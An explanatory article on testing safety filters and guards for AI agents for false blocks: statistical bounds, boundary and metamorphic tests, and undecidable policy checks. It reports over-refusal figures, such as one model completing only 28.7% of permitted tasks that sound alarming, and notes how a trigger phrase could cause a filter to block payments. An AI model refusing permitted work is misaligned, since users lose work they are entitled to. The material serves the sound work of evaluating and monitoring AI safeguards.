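Finding no false blocks in 50 benign runs limits how often the filter can fail on similar work, but this is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests. The test provides little evidence about rare inputs it left out, and an agent that works all day will encounter some of them.

### The bound from a perfect score

Suppose that the filter alters a benign run with probability $p$, and that the tester's $n$ runs are independent. The chance of seeing no alteration at all is $(1-p)^n$. If a value of $p$ would make this chance smaller than 5%, the tester can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives is

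$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, report that their defence, ReDiR, caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 benign tasks with files, databases, a terminal and the note-taking app Notion. Before each action, ReDiR condenses the conversation so far into eight learned vectors and adds them to the model's input to steer the model away from harmful actions. It works inside the model, so it isn't strictly a runtime filter, but the same calculation applies. With 50 tasks, the true rate of unnecessary refusals could still be as high as about 5.8%, or one task in 17. For the terminal alone, with ten tasks, it could be as high as 26%. Even these bounds hold only if the tasks were a random sample of what users ask for, and benchmark tasks rarely are.

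The score also counts only refusals, and ReDiR can change a benign run without refusing anything. On AgentDojo, the share of benign tasks completed rose from 83.5% to 88.7% with one model and fell with two others, from 56.7% to 54.5% and from 27.8% to 26.7%. These differences may be ordinary variation, but zero refusals doesn't rule out a real effect.

The bound fails if a developer tests several versions and reports only the clean one. A version with a true failure rate of 5% gets through 50 runs without a failure 7.7% of the time. If a developer tries ten such versions on 50 runs each, there is a 55% chance that at least one has no failures. Versions of the same defence can differ a lot. When Dai and colleagues used a smaller model to produce ReDiR's vectors, the false refusal rate ranged from 0% to 45%, depending on the number of vectors.

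Ruling out rarer failures takes far more data. To bound the rate of false blocks at 1 in 100,000 actions, a tester needs about 300,000 benign actions with no false blocks, or about 474,000 with one. Anthropic's test on 10,000 tool calls could not have given a bound below 0.03%, even if the filter had blocked none of them. Actions from the same run also tend to resemble each other, so 300,000 actions from a few hundred long runs are weaker evidence than 300,000 independent actions.

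### Small errors over long episodes

Such low rates matter because agents can take hundreds of actions in one episode. Suppose that after any benign history, the filter alters the next action with probability at most $e$. The first action then goes through unaltered with probability at least $1-e$, the first two with probability at least $(1-e)^2$, and so on. For an episode of $H$ actions,

$$\Pr[\text{the filter alters something}] \le 1 - (1-e)^H.$$

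With $e = 0.1\%$ and $H = 500$, this is 39%.

The same number limits every other difference between the filtered and unfiltered agents. A filter without side effects makes no difference to a run until it first intervenes, which is also why a replay can limit the change in success rate. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of traces with and without the filter, then over all events $A$, such as the supplier getting two receipts,

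$$\max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| \le 1 - (1-e)^H.$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A bound of 1% would mean that no outcome becomes more than one percentage point more or less likely, including outcomes that nobody thought to measure. (Differences in timing need separate treatment.)

A test measures an average rate, but the formula requires a limit that holds after every history. If the filter alters 0.1% of actions on average and each false block falls in a different episode, it can affect 50% of 500-action episodes instead of 39%. It affects fewer episodes if the false blocks cluster.

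If the test compares whole episodes, only the episodes have to be independent, not the actions within them. Suppose the equivalence margin is one percentage point. If the filter changes none of about 300 episodes, that is enough to show that it alters fewer than 1% of episodes. At 500 actions each, those episodes contain 150,000 actions.

Counting altered actions doesn't work for a defence like ReDiR, which slightly changes the probability of every token. Its training penalises this change on benign examples using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Expected divergences add up along a run, and if the total is $K$, the total variation distance between the distributions of whole runs with and without the defence is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. An average of 0.0001 per token over 5,000 tokens gives $K = 0.5$ and a bound of 50%, so the bound can allow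 a large difference over the whole run even when the change per token is tiny.

### Boundary values and uneven sampling

Random testing is a slow way to find a failure whose location the tester can guess. The spending cap allows totals up to and including 500. If a programmer writes "less than 500" instead of "at most 500", the filter wrongly blocks a payment of exactly 500. If compliant payments were equally likely to be any whole-cent amount from 0.01 to 500.00, a random test would need about 150,000 of them for a 95% chance of including 500.00. A boundary test checks 499.99, 500.00 and 500.01 straight away.

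The cap has less obvious edge cases too. The total can reach 500 in one payment or in two, such as 350 in the morning and 150 in the afternoon, and a payment just after midnight counts towards the next day's total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a filter that adds amounts this way could block a total exactly at its cap. A classifier's threshold applies to a score rather than an amount, so the tester can't work out from the written policy which inputs lie near it.

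If the tester knows only roughly which inputs are risky, stratified sampling helps. Suppose that 1% of runs involve a payment near the cap. A random sample of 3,000 runs will contain about 30 of these, and if all of them are clean, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 9.5%. If the tester instead draws 1,500 runs from each group, a clean result puts an upper bound of 0.2% on each group's failure rate. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of real use.

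Importance sampling also tests risky inputs more often than they occur in practice, and then gives each failure a smaller weight. If input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real use and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}] \cdot \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose payments between 490 and 500 make up 1 in 1,000 real payments but half of 1,000 test runs. Each failure among them has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If five of these runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate for real payments is $5 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000.

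Both methods depend on the tester's guess about where failures occur. If the filter also blocks every payment in Swiss francs, and the test contains no such payments, no weighting will reveal the problem.

### Edits that should not change the verdict

Testers can also look for failures without knowing the right decision. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a request, and check whether the filter's decision stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

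Such tests are useful because a filter can score well for the wrong reason. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes that the harmful prompts in one widely used collection all end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another mostly don't. A filter that blocked every request ending in a full stop would have scored almost perfectly on these two collections but been useless for ordinary office work. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before testing any detectors.

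Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, edited 64 recorded steps from AgentDojo, half of them labelled safe. Text from outside sources in AgentDojo often appears between tags containing the word "INFORMATION". One edit changed this word to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", another replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description, and a third did both. A placebo edit changed only the white space around the data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna judge every version three times, mixing the versions so that any drift over time would affect all of them.

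Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version. Its verdicts on the 32 safe steps varied widely:

| Version | Share of verdicts on safe steps that were "block" |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| White space changed (placebo) | 50% |
| Label changed | 36% |
| Tool renamed | 76% |
| Label changed and tool renamed | 48% |

Changing the label and renaming the tool both still had an effect after subtracting the placebo's effect. Other models were affected much less. With Luna, neither edit changed the share of blocked steps by more than about 1 percentage point over all 64 steps. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, a model trained to judge tool calls, changed its verdict on 3 of the 64 steps when the label changed.

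These edits may not have fully preserved the meaning. The new label states more clearly that the text is untrusted, and a guard might reasonably be stricter about a tool whose name it can't interpret. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have independent reviewers check that each pair was equivalent. A changed verdict therefore shows that the guard is sensitive to the edit, but someone still has to judge whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

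The experiment also shows why testers should make the edits rather than only compare existing records. Across all recorded steps, Haiku blocked 74% of safe steps that contained the original label and 0.4% of those without it. Luna's gap was 10 percentage points, but changing the label had no net effect on how often it blocked. Steps with and without the label also differ in their requests, histories and arguments, which probably explains much of both gaps.

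Larger edits are more likely to change the meaning. In *PROACT-Agent*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) convert recorded agent runs from English to Chinese and replace services with local equivalents, such as Instagram with RedNote, while keeping the safety labels. They acknowledge that matching labels don't prove that two versions mean the same thing.

### Legitimate requests that look alarming

A filter may handle ordinary benign requests well and still block legitimate work that sounds dangerous. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, built a test for this from groups of four related tasks. The tasks in a group share the same tools and general workflow, but differ in how alarming they sound and in whether the policy permits them. One group concerns a $50,000 invoice:

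| | Sounds routine | Sounds alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Add a mock invoice to a log in a test environment | "Inject" a "fabricated" invoice into a log in a quarantined test environment |
| Forbidden | Enter an "adjusted" invoice in the real accounts before an audit | Enter a falsified invoice in the real accounts to mislead auditors |

The test mainly compares permitted tasks that sound alarming with forbidden tasks that sound routine, because an agent that reacts only to wording will get both wrong. It has 1,000 groups. GPT-5.5 handled 99.5% of the forbidden tasks safely but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones. Kimi K3 was equally safe on the forbidden tasks and completed 58.7% of the permitted ones, so an agent can handle violations safely without refusing as much legitimate work as GPT-5.5 did.

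These results describe models without an added filter. Yang and colleagues also tested four models with GuardAgent, a filter that writes a program to check the agent's tool calls:

| Model | Alarming permitted tasks completed, without → with filter | Routine-sounding violations handled safely, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% → 18.2% | 99.5% → 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% → 36.4% | 91.2% → 98.9% |
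| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% → 26.0% | 87.2% → 94.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% → 26.8% | 83.5% → 91.9% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 tasks, so the drops of more than 10 points for GPT-5.5 and Nemotron are too large to be chance, though the smaller differences for the other two models could be. The same filter can therefore disrupt one agent's legitimate work and hardly affect another's, so a clean result with one model doesn't guarantee a clean result with another.

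Yang and colleagues propose a different remedy, a small model that rewrites the agent's stated reasoning before each action. After training for this purpose, the model raised GPT-5.5's completion of permitted tasks that sound alarming from 28.7% to 57.8%, without making GPT-5.5 less safe on the violations that sound routine. Before that training, it raised completion to 46.7%, but safe handling of those violations fell to 87.6%. Both increases in completion are very large changes in benign behaviour. Most users would welcome the increase to 57.8%, but a developer who promised that nothing would change should still report it.

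The completion rates don't estimate how often agents refuse ordinary requests, because few people ask an assistant to "inject" a "fabricated" invoice. The scoring is also imprecise. A language model rated each run from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Its ratings of helpfulness were within one point of a human's in 91% of comparisons, but a 1 from one rater and a 2 from the other count as agreement, even though only the 2 is a pass.

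### Finite tests with a guarantee

A finite set of tests can prove that a deterministic filter with exact rules and a small memory matches its specification, provided the filter has no more states than the tester assumes. The best-known method is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed in the 1970s. The tester can run and reset the filter but not look inside it. The specification has $n$ states, and the tester assumes that the filter has at most $m$. The tester brings the filter to the point that corresponds to each state of the specification, tries every sequence of $m - n + 1$ inputs from there, and then adds inputs that tell the states apart. If every response is right and the assumption holds, the filter will respond correctly to input sequences of any length.

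The rule "send nothing after the user revokes access", for example, has a specification with two states, before and after the revocation. A tester can tell them apart by trying to send an email. If there are three inputs (read, send and revoke) and the filter has at most four states, the tester needs at most $2 \times 3^3 = 54$ sequences. If the filter has at most 12 states, the tester needs at most $2 \times 3^{11}$, or about 354,000.

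Suppose a fault makes the filter block every hundredth email. Such a filter has to count to 100, so it has at least 100 states. It would pass all 354,000 tests, because none is longer than 13 inputs. The guarantee holds only if the filter has no more states than the assumed maximum, which the tests can't check. Nobody could list all the inputs to a classifier that reads free text, let alone its states.

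### One untested history

No black-box test can completely rule out changes to benign behaviour on untested inputs. Suppose a filter $g$ leaves every benign run unchanged and passes a finite set of tests. Let $h$ be a benign history that none of the tests reached, and let $g_h$ be a filter that behaves exactly like $g$, except that it blocks the next benign action after $h$. Both filters give the same response in every test, so the tester can't tell which one is installed.

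Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because the two filters give the same results and so lead to the same next test. If $h$ is added to the tests, the same problem arises with another untested history. If an assistant can choose among 20 calls at each step, there are about $10^{13}$ possible histories of ten actions, even without counting different arguments.

This doesn't contradict the bound for random tests. A filter that fails only after $h$ does little harm while $h$ is rare. But $h$ may become common later, or someone may cause it deliberately. For example, if a phrase in an email triggers a false block, a person who knows the phrase can use it to stop the assistant from paying an invoice.

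Excluding $g_h$ requires examining how the filter works. If the filter is a page of exact rules, a proof can show that it has no special case for $h$, but no comparable method exists for a large classifier.

### Rules that no program can fully check

Developers would like a tool that reads a set of rules and reports whether they could ever block benign work. Ray proves that even a simpler question, whether a policy ever forbids anything, is undecidable for a sufficiently rich policy language, meaning that no program can answer it for every policy.

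The language can imitate any computer program if its rules can raise, lower and test for zero two counters. Ray turns a program for such a two-counter machine into a policy whose current state records which instruction comes next. Each time the agent performs an action called `tick`, the policy carries out one instruction on its counters. The policy forbids the `tick` that would end the program, so it forbids something exactly when the program eventually stops. By Turing's halting problem, no general method can decide whether a program stops, so none can decide whether such a policy ever forbids anything.

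The result also applies to transparency. If the developer intended to allow everything, then every run is benign, and a filter that enforces the constructed policy leaves benign behaviour unchanged exactly when the program never stops. A tool that could check every filter in this language for transparency would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such tool can exist. Running the filter is still easy, because it only has to carry out one instruction at a time. A developer may also be able to prove that a particular filter is transparent.

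More limited languages avoid the problem. Ray describes one in which counters can only go up and the rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. It covers spending caps per recipient, quotas, and the ban on sending after access is revoked. Two simplifications make analysis possible:

- Above the cap, the exact total no longer matters. For a cap of 500 in whole units, the analysis needs only the values 0 to 500 and one more for "over the cap".
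- Each recipient has a separate counter, so if the rules can ever block a payment, they can do so in a run with a single recipient.

A program can then search all the remaining cases. Its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, although the search may take exponential time. Ray's accompanying code checks the simplifications exhaustively only for caps up to 3 and traces of up to five actions, and the written proof covers the rest.

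Small additions to a policy language can take a rule outside this fragment. For example, the rule "Refunds to a customer may not exceed that customer's payments" compares two counters. The difference between two rising counters can go up and down, so allowing such comparisons freely can make the checking problem undecidable again. Developers who want to check their rules automatically should therefore consider which features a policy language allows before choosing it.

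### When use changes after testing

A clean result applies to the mix of work in the test. Suppose the filter blocks every payment in Swiss francs, and these make up 1 in 100,000 payments. If the company then opens an office in Zurich and that share rises to 5%, false blocks become 5,000 times as common, even though the filter hasn't changed.

Guards can also fail when they are used with new tools. Dai and colleagues compared ReDiR with MAGE, a guard that keeps a safety-focused memory of the conversation. They had trained MAGE on file tasks, and it made no unnecessary refusals on 20 benign file tasks. It made unnecessary refusals in 3 of 10 database tasks and 2 of 10 terminal tasks. The file tasks alone would have suggested an upper bound of 14% on the rate of unnecessary refusals.

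Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a simple lookup table that stores, for each tool name, whether most of its recorded uses were unsafe. On AgentDojo it had an F1 score of 0.90, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. When they built the table without one type of work, such as banking, and tested it on that type, the score fell to 0.50. Most of the tool names were missing from the table, and it labelled all of those steps safe. Where the tool name was in the table, it wrongly flagged 64 of 68 safe steps. Testers can imitate such a shift before deployment by holding back a whole type of work, rather than a random selection of steps, while they develop the filter.

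Updating the agent's model can have a similar effect on filters that read the model's internal activity. Llorente-Saguer fitted a detector to the base version of a small Gemma 3 model and applied it to the instruction-trained version. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a detector fitted directly to the instruction-trained version. A developer who lowered the threshold to catch more harmful prompts would get more false blocks. The detector's AUC fell only from about 0.98 to 0.92, so someone watching only that average score might have missed the problem.

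Monitoring after deployment can catch some of these changes. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 benign actions a day and the filter normally blocks one of them wrongly. If reviewers read every block and raise an alarm at six or more false blocks in a day, chance alone will trigger the alarm about once in four and a half years. If the rate rises to five false blocks a day, the alarm will go off after 2.6 days on average. Counting false blocks separately for each kind of task helps detect a problem that affects only a few users. But if the filter wrongly blocks only 1 in 100,000 benign actions, this assistant will have about one false block every 100 days, so monitoring is also slow to find very rare failures.

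Reviewing blocked actions also misses other changes, such as the filter removing a tool from the agent's list. To find these, a developer can keep running a small random share of low-risk tasks without the filter and compare the results with those of filtered runs. When monitoring finds a problem, the developer can return the affected rule to shadow operation, correct it, and add the case to a permanent set of tests. Passing those tests shows that the known failures are gone, but it doesn't provide a new $3/n$ bound, because the developer has adjusted the filter to pass those cases. For a classifier, the count of clean runs has to restart from zero with fresh tasks after every retraining.
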